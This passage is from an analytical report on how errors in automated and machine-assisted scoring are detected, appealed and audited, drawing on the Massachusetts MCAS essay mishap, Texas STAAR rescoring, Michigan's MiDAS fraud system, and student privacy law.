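States would also have to disclose the damages they were entitled to but did not collect. An agency that waives a penalty to keep a vendor cooperative before the next test has little reason to announce it. Without those figures, a contract with strict but unenforced terms would be classed as strict in the comparison.

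## Who actually finds the errors?

A state can penalise a testing company only after somebody has noticed a mistake. In Massachusetts in 2025, that person was a schoolteacher.

In mid-July a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' essays on the MCAS, the state test, did not match their scores, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, found two essays that seemed to be off by one and two points. A third had received zero out of seven, and Crocker-Roberge gave it six, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Boston.com report. ClassCloud, an AI company with a newsletter for schools, reports that Crocker-Roberge read nearly 1,000 essays.

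Once the state education department knew, its vendor, Cognia, investigated and arranged for the affected essays to be rescored. The department also rechecked the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches. The final count was about 1,400 wrong scores, in 145 districts, out of some 750,000 essays. The department said it had resolved the problem by early August. The public learned of the errors only after the television station NBC10 reported them.

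The department told Boston.com that the fault had affected an average of one or two students in each of the 145 districts. If the other figures are right, the average was nearly 10 (1,400 ÷ 145). The department may have meant a typical small district, or each school.

It described the cause only as a "temporary technical issue". Two second-hand accounts of the cause contradict each other. ClassCloud's newsletter says the engine took points from students who quoted the passage without quotation marks, while AI for Education's *AI + Education Weekly Update* (2025) says the quotation marks were there. If the marks were missing, the engine may only have applied a rule too harshly. If they were there and the engine did not register them, something probably damaged the text before scoring, and the same fault could have affected other punctuation.

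### Why the human check may have missed it

Before adopting its engine, Massachusetts had it rescore close to 400,000 answers from the 2018 tests, and the engine met nearly all of the state's criteria, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019). A trial like that shows whether an engine can imitate human scorers, but not whether a company will run it correctly on every batch of essays seven years later.

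To find scoring errors, Massachusetts relies on people reading a sample of student answers. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page from the state education department (DESE), says that in grades 3 to 8 the engine gives the first score and human scorers read 10% of the answers. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from the engine and one from a person.

If all 1,400 faulty essays came from grades 3 to 8 and the sample was random, human scorers should have read about 140 of them. Chance would shift that number by only about 20 either way, so they almost certainly read more than 100. Yet the department says it learned of the problem from the reports that districts send in.

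Nobody has explained this publicly, but one likely reason is that the people monitoring the check were looking at averages. If the engine and human scorers normally match on 70% of essays, the minimum in New Jersey's contract, and never match on those with faulty scores, how far the match rate falls depends on which essays the monitors group together.

| Essays grouped together | Read by humans | Faulty essays among those read | Fall in match rate | Ordinary chance variation |
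|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 750,000 | 75,000 | 140 | 0.13 points | ±0.3 points |
| One question, 70,000 essays | 7,000 | 140 | 1.4 points | ±1.1 points |
| One batch of 2,800, half of them faulty | 280 | 140 | 35 points | ±5.4 points |

The fault is invisible in the first row and would look like a slightly bad week in the second. Only someone checking batch by batch would see that something had broken, and grouping the results that way takes almost no extra work. Crocker-Roberge told Boston.com that a 10% human check may not be enough for high-stakes results, which is a reasonable worry. By this arithmetic, though, doubling the sample would not have helped much, because the match rate would have fallen by the same amount and chance variation across the whole state would still have hidden the drop.

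The state could also have looked for very large gaps between human and engine scores. A six from a human and a zero from the engine ought to be rare enough to investigate every time. However, the other two Lowell essays were off by only one and two points, which looks like ordinary disagreement between two scorers.

Another possible explanation is that the fault occurred after the human scorers had finished, for example when Cognia moved scores from one system to another. Or the human scorers may have corrected the wrong scores they saw, one at a time, without anyone asking why there were so many. In that case the 1,400 would be only the essays that the check never reached. Cognia could show which explanation is right by publishing the human scores, with their dates, for the affected essays in the sample. If it also published the cause, outsiders could judge whether 1,400 is a complete count.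 If the fault affected every essay that passed through one server on one afternoon, Cognia could list them all, but if it affected scattered essays, checking random batches could easily have missed some.

### What changed afterwards

Cognia's contract runs for five years from July 2024 and is worth $179.6 million, according to *Update on MCAS Contract* (Johnston, 2024), a memo to the state board. Three companies bid for it. Johnston, then acting commissioner, listed more automated scoring among the improvements because it would return results sooner. Neither the memo nor the department's statement about the error mentions a penalty, so it is unclear whether Cognia lost any money.

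The process for reporting errors has hardly changed. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) gave districts from August 6 to 11 to report problems with their results. The Lowell report came weeks earlier, in mid-July, although both the district and the department described it as falling within the reporting period. Massachusetts DESE's *2026 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2026) set a window of August 5 to 10, which is four working days in a month when most teachers are on holiday. The 2026 schedule no longer says that the department will refuse to review late reports, but late corrections still won't appear in the score reports that families receive.

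The reporting tool was not designed for doubtful scores either. Massachusetts DESE's *MCAS Early Release Data* (2026), a set of training slides, lists what schools can use it for: wrong student numbers, special accommodations, reasons for not taking part, and duplicate records. A teacher who thinks an essay deserved six points has to report it another way, as the Lowell teacher did.

The Lowell teacher could spot the problem because Massachusetts shows schools their students' essays along with the scores. From spring 2027, third-, fourth- and fifth-graders will write two extended responses of one or two paragraphs instead of essays. Massachusetts DESE's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* says that the state will not release individual students' answers to these, which both human scorers and the engine will score. Schools will still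 get individual essays in the higher grades when the state releases the question. If a similar fault affects third-graders' scores in 2027, their teachers will not have the answers to check the scores against. The department is treating these answers as it already treats written answers in maths and science, which people score. It would be better to treat them like essays, since a machine will score most of them.

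### A yearly review that found more

Texas found errors through a routine check that did not depend on complaints. Each year the state's experts review "text entry" answers, in which a student types a number, a word or a phrase. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the 2026 review covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores on about 1.7% of them. About 27,200 students in grades 6 to 8 and the first high school English course got extra credit on reading tests. Nine schools and five districts received a better accountability rating. A middle school in Galveston went from a D to a C, with 75 points.

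The agency's spokesperson said that none of these answers had gone through the automated scoring engine. Presumably a computer had compared them with a list of accepted answers that left out some correct ones. An expert who decides that a phrase deserves credit can award it to everyone who typed that phrase, so the review takes fairly little work. Students don't write identical essays, so a state can't correct thousands of them with a single decision.

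The Texas rate of 1.7% is about nine times the Massachusetts rate of 0.19%. This doesn't show that Texas's short answers were scored worse, because Texas reviewed a whole type of question while Massachusetts followed up a complaint. A state that looks harder finds more errors, and may then appear less competent than one that doesn't. The Texas review is also some evidence that agencies can find their own mistakes. Texas ran it itself and published an awkward result, though the result raised scores and so upset few people.

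The state could try the same approach on its automatic zeros, starting with essays just under the minimum word count or just over the limit for copied text, where a wrong zero is most likely.

### Drops that someone has to explain

Before machine scoring, state officials sometimes caught a company's mistake by comparing results with those of an earlier year. In 1999 a statistician for Tennessee's education department spotted a fall in two out of every three TerraNova scores across the state, and asked the company that published the test, CTB/McGraw-Hill, to check. A programming error had made the percentile rankings too low for weak students and too high for strong ones. *More Errors Are Seen In the Scoring of Tests, Boston Researchers Say* (Galley, 2003) reports that about 250,000 students in six states had wrong results. According to Education Week, Connecticut officials later saw that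 written answers had scored substantially lower than in the same company's pilot a year earlier.

This method works best when the error is sudden and affects many people. The 1,400 essays in Massachusetts were far too few to move a state average. A slow change is harder to diagnose, because the comparison shows that scores have moved but not why. New York recently had this problem when its reading scores for grades 3 to 5 fell steeply and the state promised to investigate. Zimmer (2026), in *New York finds no errors in steep reading score drops*, reports that the review found no mistakes in calculation or procedure, and no specific cause. The drop may have nothing to do with scoring. But an engine that learned from increasingly strict human scorers could produce the same pattern, and a review of calculations and procedures would find nothing wrong.

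Comparisons also need staff. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution spent a year investigating testing nationwide and examined more than 100 testing failures. It found that states short of money for professional staff often left "contractors to police themselves", according to THE Journal's *Rampant Errors Call into Question the Value of High-Stakes Testing* (2013).

Boston College researcher Kathleen Rhoades counted 137 large testing errors that had become public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Standardized Tests Don’t Always Make the Grade*. She and George Madaus found one reported error for 1976 and 14 for 1999. A publisher's spokesperson told Galley that the rise could simply reflect more testing, and Rhoades added that people were also examining scores more closely. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from the counts how much each contributed, because nobody knows how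 many errors went unnoticed in either year.

A state could estimate that number by planting errors. Before the human check, it would change the scores of 100 randomly chosen essays, keep a list, and put the right scores back afterwards. If the check flagged 20 of them, it would be catching about a fifth of errors. If it also flagged 50 real errors, there would be around

50 ÷ 0.20 = 250

real errors in total, provided that the planted ones resembled the real ones. No state appears to have published such a test. It would cost very little, and it would replace a good deal of guessing about what a 10% check is worth.

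Until someone does this, the cases themselves are the best guide to what each kind of check can catch.

| Check | Sudden fault | Slow drift | Bias against a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read a random sample | Yes, if staff look at each batch separately | Only if the scorers' own standards stay the same | Yes, if the sample includes enough of the group |
| Teachers see essays and scores | Yes, if the error is large | Unlikely | Unlikely, since a teacher sees few students |
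| Officials compare years | Yes, if it affects many students | They see a change but may not find the cause | Only if they compare each group |
| Outsiders audit the system | Usually too late for that year's students | Yes, if old essays are available | Yes, if the auditor can see who wrote what |

Bias against a group is the error least likely to be found by accident. A teacher in one school can't tell that an engine takes half a point from a certain kind of writer across the state. Researchers have found such gaps by comparing scores across groups, as staff at the Educational Testing Service did in 2012 with their own engine. Perelman, in *Statement from Les Perelman, Ph.D., to MA BESE on “Automated Test Scoring”*, pointed the Massachusetts board to two of their studies, in which the engine had scored some essays significantly lower than people did. A company can evidently find bias in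 its own product and publish the results if it looks. The state's own trial also broke the results down by group, but a trial before adoption can't show whether later versions of the engine are biased.

### Audits that lawmakers ordered

Proposals for audit bodies are easier to judge against cases where a legislature has required an outside examination. In spring 2015, Florida's new online tests broke down in many schools, and the legislature ordered an independent study of whether the results were valid. A panel chosen by the governor and the leaders of both chambers picked the examiners, so the choice was not up to the education department or the vendor, the American Institutes for Research, whose testing division later became Cambium Assessment.

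Two consultancies, Alpine Testing Solutions and edCount, carried out the examination. Their report, *Independent Verification of the Psychometric Validity for the Florida Standards Assessment* (2015), found problems with almost every aspect of how the state had given the tests, and estimated that these problems had affected between 1% and 5% of students on each test. It nevertheless supported using the scores to judge groups, such as schools. It advised against using a score as the only reason to hold back a student whose test had gone wrong, refuse them a diploma or require them to take a remedial course.

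This was more useful than a verdict of valid or invalid because it matched the strength of the evidence to the stakes of each use. The education commissioner treated the study as a vindication of the test, while the state's superintendents said they had lost confidence in the system, and each side could find support in the study. But the study measured the damage from crashes that everyone already knew about. It is less clear that it would have discovered a less obvious fault like the one in Massachusetts.

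New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits to continue year after year. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a rule that an employer may not use certain automated tools to choose candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer has to publish a summary and notify candidates. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

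If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require anyone to check whether the tool picks good workers.

Few employers appear to have complied. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. As under the federal rules on high-impact AI, an employer can avoid the requirements by calling its software an aid, and outsiders can't tell whether that description is honest.

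New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with its rules on hiring software. A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that the city had received two complaints in two years. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors also called the city's information line to report problems with hiring software, and three-quarters of their calls went to the wrong place.

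Two complaints from a city with millions of workers are weak evidence that the software treats candidates fairly, because candidates mostly can't tell when it hasn't. A rejected candidate sees neither the score nor anyone else's application, and so has less to go on than the teacher in Lowell, who at least had the essay.

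## Do appeals reach the people who were wrongly scored?

The Lowell teacher got about 1,400 scores corrected by telling a principal about a few odd ones. Texas has a formal procedure for disputing scores, which schools used more than 64,000 times in spring 2026, and thousands of scores were raised as a result. Districts mostly chose which answers to dispute, so it is harder to tell whether the disputes reached the students with the worst scoring errors.

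### Asking for a rescore in Texas

In Texas, a rescore is a fresh reading by a human scorer. Educators and students can ask for one, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* from ESC Region 13, a regional centre that supports school districts. The Longview News-Journal reports that parents can too. But families cannot apply to the state directly, because the district's testing coordinator has to enter the request in an online system and attach a purchase order number, according to *Reporting Events*, the Texas Assessment Program's manual for coordinators.

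The state charges the district $50 for a rescore unless the score rises. It never lowers a score on review, so a student risks only the fee.

Districts file requests during a "data verification window", when they also correct names and dates of birth. For the December 2025 tests, the window ran from January 15 to January 29, 2026. In a bulletin that month, the Texas Education Agency (2026) said that the final data for school ratings would include only changes districts submitted in time, and that results would reach the website for families by January 28. A parent who relied on the website might have had one day to read the score, doubt it and persuade the district to file. The agency had moved some dates that winter to fit in a new round of automatic rescoring, so parents may normally have longer.

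December is also when many students retake a test they have failed. After the spring tests, the state sends districts images of the essays if it has released the test to the public. It sends no images after the December tests, so the students who may need an appeal most have less to base one on.

Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026) explains that districts could file for rescoring of the spring 2026 high school tests while the scores were preliminary, and that the scores became final in July. Rescoring results arrive weeks after school ends. Until then, a student may expect to spend the next year in a remedial class or miss out on athletics because of a score that rescoring will change.

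### Who files, and who pays

The figures below cover written answers on the spring reading tests. The 2025 count of raised scores is from July of that year, when the agency was still processing requests.

| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | No statewide figure | – |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 | About 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

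Menchaca quotes Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, who says that districts rarely asked for rescores in the past. She attributes the increase in requests to superintendents talking to one another and to news coverage of machine scoring. Requests could therefore rise without any change in the scoring, so their number is a poor measure of how many scores are wrong.

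It is also unclear whether the state counts review requests by answer or by test. Dallas says it asked for a review of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, well above the state's total for that spring. Both figures can be right if one request covers a whole test, since each student writes three answers.

*Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that more than 250 districts and charter school networks requested rescoring in 2026, and that nearly 90% of them got at least one score raised. Texas has about 1,200 districts and charter networks, so roughly four out of five did not request any. North East ISD, in San Antonio, reviewed its scores and decided that requests would not help its students or its ratings. Other districts may have lacked the staff to read hundreds of essays in two weeks.

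If the state charged for every unsuccessful request in 2026, districts owed about

(64,489 − 13,300) × $50 ≈ $2.6 million

or roughly $190 for each score that rose. Arlington paid more than $170,000 for about 4,300 rescores in 2025, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. A district can justify that expense because a few higher scores may lift a school's rating. For a family, a one-in-five chance of success means it will probably lose $50.

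Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, said that parents at his school were unlikely to take that gamble because most of its students come from low-income families, according to a Dallas Morning News story that the Longview News-Journal republished. In 2025 the district took the risk for them and submitted 59 of the school's tests for rescoring. Human scorers raised the scores on 22 of them, and seven students went from failing English to passing. A student with the same score in a district that did not file kept the failing result unless the family knew about the procedure and could afford to use it.

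A district's interests also differ from a student's. Arlington's superintendent, Matt Smith, told CBS News that the district had students "in a marginal range" and wanted someone else to look at their work. Prioritising those students is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it favours students near a boundary over those whose scores are most inaccurate.

### What a raised score can show

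In 2026 the engine had first scored 58% of the answers that were later raised, and humans had first scored 42%. At first sight this counts against the engine, and some districts have cited raised scores as evidence that machine scoring fails. But humans give the first score to only about a quarter of answers, so

human-scored answers: 42% ÷ 25% = 1.68

engine-scored answers: 58% ÷ 75% = 0.77

Per answer, the state raised human scores about twice as often as engine scores. The engine sends the most doubtful answers to humans, so this difference doesn't by itself show that humans are twice as likely to be wrong. Suppose Texas had 100,000 written answers, humans scored all 15,000 hard ones and 10,000 ordinary ones, and districts disputed 2% of each kind.

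| Kind of answer | Number | Disputed | Share of disputed answers raised | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, first scored by humans | 15,000 | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| Ordinary, first scored by humans | 10,000 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Ordinary, first scored by the engine | 75,000 | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |

In this example, the humans and the engine do equally well on ordinary answers, yet human scorers account for 110 of the 260 raised scores, or 42%. Hard answers alone can produce the whole difference. Districts' choices about which scores to dispute could also distort the figures in either direction. For example, coordinators who distrust the machine will dispute more of its scores if they can tell which answers it scored.

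Another problem is that the state only raises scores. Going by the 2024 figures for tenth-grade essays, humans rereading a random sample of engine-scored work would raise roughly a quarter of the scores and lower about as many, even if the engine was working as designed. The statewide success rates of 28% and 21% are therefore not alarming in themselves. If anything, they are lower than one might expect when districts choose the answers they think were scored too low, perhaps because some requests were for short answers, on which scorers agree more often.

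A Texas appeals court made a similar point in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had sued the education commissioner, Mike Morath, partly over machine scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring shows whether the engine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". He is correct about any single essay, but a consistent pattern across many essays is better evidence of which one was right.

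In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on the ten-point essay scale. The district's success rate in other grades works out to about 30%. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up. Ordinary disagreement between scorers could explain this only if Dallas had unusual luck or skill in choosing third-grade essays.

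An essay that gets zero for ideas also gets zero for conventions, which may explain the size of the increases. If two new scorers each give such an essay one mark for ideas, its marks for conventions count too, and the total can rise from 0 to as much as 6. But the rule applies in every grade, so it doesn't explain why third grade stood out. The agency told Alpine, a small West Texas district that had questioned its results, that such discrepancies reflect "the inherent variability in evaluating writing". That is a reasonable explanation for a success rate of 25%, but not for one of 85%. Separating the third-grade results by who first scored the answers would have been a useful start.

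### Six schools in Arlington

The agency also says in its defence that few scores were raised. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a republished Texas Tribune story, reports that 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026 and that less than 0.5% of written answers had their scores changed. But districts disputed only about 2% of the tests, and the percentage of all scores that changed depends mainly on how many people asked for rescoring.

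Morath made a related argument about school ratings in September 2025. He said that rescoring has "almost no impact" on the ratings at the state level and put the likely change at 0.18%, according to Citizen Portal's *TEA commissioner defends A–F ratings, explains STAAR equating and standard‑setting to board* (2025), an AI-written summary of a public meeting. If he meant the share of schools whose rating would change, that is about 16 of the state's 9,100 schools.

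Arlington's school district filed 4,370 rescoring requests in June. Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* (2025) reports that in late July the state agency told the district that a problem on the state's side would keep the new scores out of the ratings. The state published the ratings in August anyway, and the district appealed. The agency later changed the ratings of six schools in Arlington alone.

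In December the agency wrote that "multiple Arlington ISD campuses received inaccurate A-F ratings". According to Arlington ISD (2025), Berry Elementary went from an F to a D, Peach Elementary from a D to a C, two schools from a C to a B and two from a B to an A. The district's overall score rose from 76 points to 77. For almost four months, parents choosing a school had seen a grade that the state knew might be wrong.

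Those six schools are about 8% of the 72 in Arlington that had received a letter grade. The commissioner's 0.18% and Arlington's 8% can both be right, because rescoring can change a school's rating only if someone submits its essays, and most districts did not. If every district had filed as many requests as Arlington, far more than 16 schools would probably have changed grade. But Arlington had reason to expect unusually large gains, so 8% is likely too high for the whole state.

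The results in 2026 were less dramatic. Arlington ISD (2026) submitted 3,268 answers for rescoring, and 22% received higher scores. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests, and 34% received higher scores. Dallas estimated that requested and automatic rescores together raised five schools by a letter grade. This time the state counted the new scores before it published the ratings.

Rescoring makes the ratings more accurate for some schools but less comparable between districts. Two schools with identical essays can get different grades because one school's district filed 3,000 rescoring requests and the other's filed none.

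A district that misses the rescoring window can still appeal the rating itself. In 2026, districts had four weeks to appeal after the preliminary ratings came out. An independent panel makes a recommendation, but the commissioner decides, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Final 2024 & 2025 Accountability Ratings*. The commissioner can also replace the elected school board of a district whose schools fail for several years, so the same official may decide an appeal and later act on the result. Arlington won its appeal, so appeals are not pointless, but a district facing a takeover might reasonably want someone else to decide.

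### Rescoring without a request

In September 2025 Texas passed House Bill 8, which replaces the STAAR tests from the 2027–28 school year and requires some automatic rescoring. The Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that if one more point on a written answer would lift a student to the next performance level on a reading test, the agency must rescore the answer at no cost to the district. Districts can still request other rescores, and the Legislature made the state pay for those that raise a score.

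The Texas Education Agency acted before the deadline. Its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* announced that humans would reread these students' essays beginning with the December 2025 high school tests, and the practice was also in use for the spring 2026 tests.

This rule is probably the best part of the Texas procedure. A student no longer needs an alert teacher, a willing district or $50, and the state concentrates on essays where one point would change the student's performance level. The agency has not said how many essays the rule covers. As a rough guess, if a test has about 50 points and scores are spread evenly, about 6% of students would be one point short of one of the three boundaries between the four performance levels. That is around 190,000 of the 3.2 million students, or three times the number of requests.

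The rule chooses students by their distance from a boundary, regardless of how wrong their scores might be, so the largest errors are the most likely to make a student ineligible for an automatic rescore. Suppose an engine fault gives a zero to an essay that deserved six points, as in one of the Lowell cases, and the student finishes five points below the passing mark. The student would have passed with the correct score but is too far below the mark for an automatic rescore, while a student whose essay was marked down by a single point can get one.

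The rule also leaves out students who are two points short. One district left the one-point cases to the state and submitted the two-point cases itself, according to Bot Mutiny. Texas could cover the larger errors by adding a second trigger that a computer could check in minutes, such as a zero for a student whose other answers earned most of the available points.

The new test will make the timing harder. Students will write their essays in the first half of April and take the rest of the test in May, and the agency must report results within two business days after testing closes. It can't know who is one point short until it has scored the May questions, so humans would have those two days to reread the essays, unless the state changes scores after reporting them.

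Students who graduate after August 31, 2027 will no longer have to pass the tenth-grade English test, but wrong scores will still affect remedial classes and school ratings.

### Michigan, where silence counted as guilt

A Texas student who never asks for a rescore keeps the original score, but unemployed workers in Michigan lost much more when they never answered a question.

The state's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in October 2013 to compare claimants' reports with employers' reports. When they did not match, the software flagged possible fraud. Sometimes the software itself created the mismatch by spreading a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so that someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have been paid in both months.

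MiDAS then sent the claimant a short online questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information, and gave them ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to accounts on the agency's website that people had stopped checking because their benefits had ended months or years earlier. If the claimant didn't reply, the software could find them guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the file. They then had thirty days to appeal, but the notice of the decision sometimes went to an old address.

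The agency demanded repayment of the benefits with interest, plus a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds without going to court. For many people, the first sign of an accusation was a missing tax refund, and by then the time to appeal had passed.

Michigan had an appeal procedure, but it failed because due process also requires notice, and the notice did not reach people. The errors came to light on a large scale only when the agency reviewed its old cases without waiting for appeals. It found that about 93% of some 22,000 fully automatic fraud findings were wrong. It also overturned about 44% of a further 31,000 or so cases in which staff had played some part. Employees evidently stopped some of the software's errors but let many through, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

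The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015, after claimants had sued in federal court, and it settled that case in early 2017. It refunded about $21 million. People who had lost homes or filed for bankruptcy sought compensation beyond the money the state had taken. The state argued that they had sued too late. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2019, because the time limit for suing began when the agency took their money. In 2022 it ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their right to due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a court gave final approval to the settlement in 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began.

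In 2017 claimants also sued the companies behind the system in a separate federal case. The defendants were FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS; CSG Government Solutions, which helped manage the project; and SAS, the company that calculated Houston's teacher scores. The companies argued that the Constitution did not bind them because they were private businesses. In 2018 a federal judge allowed the due process claims against them to go ahead, reasoning that companies so closely involved in a government decision might count as acting for the state. The ruling gave people harmed by vendor software an important opening, but it was preliminary and did not establish that the companies were liable, and the $20 million came from the state.

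In both Michigan and Texas, people got help they had not known to ask for. In Michigan, a review of every case found tens of thousands of errors that individual appeals had missed. In Texas, automatic rescoring reaches students whose districts would never have requested it. The comparison is limited to who received a correction, because essay scores affect a person's life far less than fraud penalties do, and Michigan's error rate was far higher than anything the Texas data suggest.

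### How many wrong scores nobody disputes

Texas raised 13,300 scores in 2026, but to judge how well its procedure works, it also needs to know how many other scores were too low and left uncorrected.

The state could find out by having two pairs of scorers do a blind reading, as they would to test the engine, of a random sample of, say, 5,000 written answers, including automatic zeros and answers that nobody had disputed. If both pairs gave an answer more points than it had officially received, the state would count it as scored too low. The scorers would also have to be free to give fewer points, because if they could only raise scores, ordinary disagreement would look like error.

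If the sample of 5,000 answers showed that 1% had received too few points, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. Students wrote roughly 9.6 million answers in 2026, so the state could estimate that between 69,000 and 123,000 were scored too low. The 13,300 raised scores would then equal between 11% and 19% of those answers. The share of errors actually corrected would be lower, since in some cases the second reader was just more generous.

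The sample should include enough answers to report separately on districts that filed no requests and on schools where most families have low incomes. At $10 a reading, 20,000 readings would cost $200,000, less than a tenth of what districts probably paid in 2026 for requests that changed nothing. If the error rate were the same in districts that filed no requests as in those that filed thousands, the state would know roughly how many students in the districts without requests had wrong scores that no one had disputed.

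## Can the public inspect the system without exposing students or trade secrets?

A blind rereading of 5,000 answers would show children's writing to people who neither teach them nor work for the testing company. Some parents would object, and privacy is the most sympathetic reason a state can give for keeping its scoring system closed. But the law forbids less of this sharing than one might expect.

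### How a vendor comes to hold the essays

FERPA normally requires a parent's written consent before a school discloses information that identifies a pupil. No state could test millions of children if it needed consent for each one, so the regulations make exceptions.

Under the school official exception, a school may treat a contractor like a member of staff. The contractor must do work the school would otherwise give to employees, and the school must directly control how the contractor uses and keeps the records, according to the rule as FindLaw reproduces it. The studies exception covers organisations that develop or validate certain tests on a school's behalf.

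The audit or evaluation exception probably fits a state test best, because the state department hires the vendor. It lets the state's "authorized representatives" see student records to audit or evaluate a publicly supported programme, according to *What conditions apply to disclosure of information* on eCFR, the government's online text of the rule. The state and its representative must first sign an agreement that lists the information to be shared and describes the work in enough detail to show that it qualifies (FindLaw has the full list of the agreement's requirements).

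This exception also lets a state name an outside examiner as its representative and share essays without asking each family for consent, so FERPA alone does not justify refusing an independent audit.

The exception a school uses to share records affects what parents can find out. According to a handout from Kennesaw State University, schools must record disclosures they make for an audit or evaluation but not those they make to school officials. A parent who asks who has received a child's records might therefore learn about an auditor who read one essay but not about a contractor, treated as a school official, that stores all the child's records.

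Under any of these exceptions, the recipient may use identifying information only for the purpose it was shared for. The Department of Education can bar a company that breaks this rule from student records for at least five years. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that families can't sue under FERPA. They can only complain to the Department, which has lost almost half its staff.

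### What a family may see and change

Parents have the right to inspect their child's education records, and this right passes to the student at 18. In a letter, the U.S. Department of Education explains that these include records kept by "a party acting for the agency or institution", so an essay on Cambium's servers should count as an education record. The condition code, the engine's confidence estimate and a note of whether a person read the essay should count too, if the vendor stores them under the student's name. Families can also ask for a reasonable explanation of a record, which may be the closest federal law comes to a right to reasons for an essay score.

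A school has up to 45 days to show the record, but Texas districts had two weeks to request a rescore after the December 2025 tests.

A parent who thinks a record is inaccurate or misleading can ask the school to amend it, and can get a hearing if the school refuses, under eCFR's *What Are the Procedures for Amending Education Records?* But the U.S. Department of Education has told parents that this right does not cover "substantive decisions made by school officials, such as grades or other evaluations". Congress wanted to let families correct wrongly recorded marks without making every disputed mark grounds for a hearing under a privacy law. A family that loses the hearing can add a statement of disagreement to the file.

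Software makes it harder to separate a factual error in a student's record from an official's judgement. Suppose an engine labels an essay "copied" when the student wrote it. The label is a statement of fact, so a parent could fairly argue that the record is inaccurate. The school would answer that the label is part of the score. Even if the parent won, the school would only have to correct the label under FERPA, and the family would still need a rescore to get the points.

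### May a company train its models on the essays?

Cambium trains Texas's engine on Texas essays to score the Texas test, which is clearly within the purpose for which it holds the essays. It is less clear whether a company may use the same essays to improve an engine it sells to other states. If the essays still identify students, FERPA's limit on reuse should prevent this unless the state has agreed to it as part of the work. If the company has removed all identifying information, FERPA no longer applies.

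An essay can identify its writer even after the name is removed. FERPA's test is whether a reasonable person in the school community could work out who the student is. A girl who writes about her brother's accident in a town of 2,000 people has probably identified herself to her neighbours. Nobody can check three million essays for such passages by hand, and software would miss some.

New York passed a stricter law, Education Law 2-d, in 2014, after parents protested against plans to store student records with a national data project called inBloom. It bars the sale of identifying student information and its release for commercial purposes. The state's regulations count using the data to develop or improve products for students as a commercial purpose. A testing company might argue that this wording doesn't cover its engines because it sells them to governments, not students. The law also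 helps the public inspect these arrangements by requiring each school district or state agency to publish information about its contracts, including what the contractor will use the data for, what will happen to the data when the contract ends, and how parents can challenge its accuracy.

California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), also passed in 2014, puts duties directly on companies that run online services for schools, whatever their contracts say. These companies may not sell students' information, use it for targeted advertising or build profiles of students for non-school purposes. As passed, the act expressly allows a company to use de-identified student information to improve its own educational products. Many states, including Texas, later adopted similar laws.

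Privacy statutes therefore leave it largely to the contract whether student responses can be used for training, and a clause like Rupp's can require the state's permission. States have a practical need for such a clause. Florida Department of Education's *Scoring of B.E.S.T. Writing in 2023–2024 and Beyond* (2023), a slide presentation for school leaders, explains that half of Cambium's engine is a language model built from "a large number of responses" and then adjusted to each essay question. The slides do not identify whose responses these were. If they came from several states, one state's student responses are being used to score students in another.

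If a contract only requires the company to delete students' essays, the company may still have a model trained on them. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Edmodo, an education technology company, to delete models it had built from children's data without proper permission. A state that wants such models deleted should require it in the contract.

### The PowerSchool breach

PowerSchool sells software that schools use to keep student records. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen login to enter its customer support portal and copied data from schools across North America. The company discovered the theft on December 28 and told schools on January 7. The news site BleepingComputer reported that the intruder claimed to have taken records on about 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers. The stolen data included names and addresses and, for some people, Social Security numbers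 and medical information. The records taken from Toronto went back to 1985.

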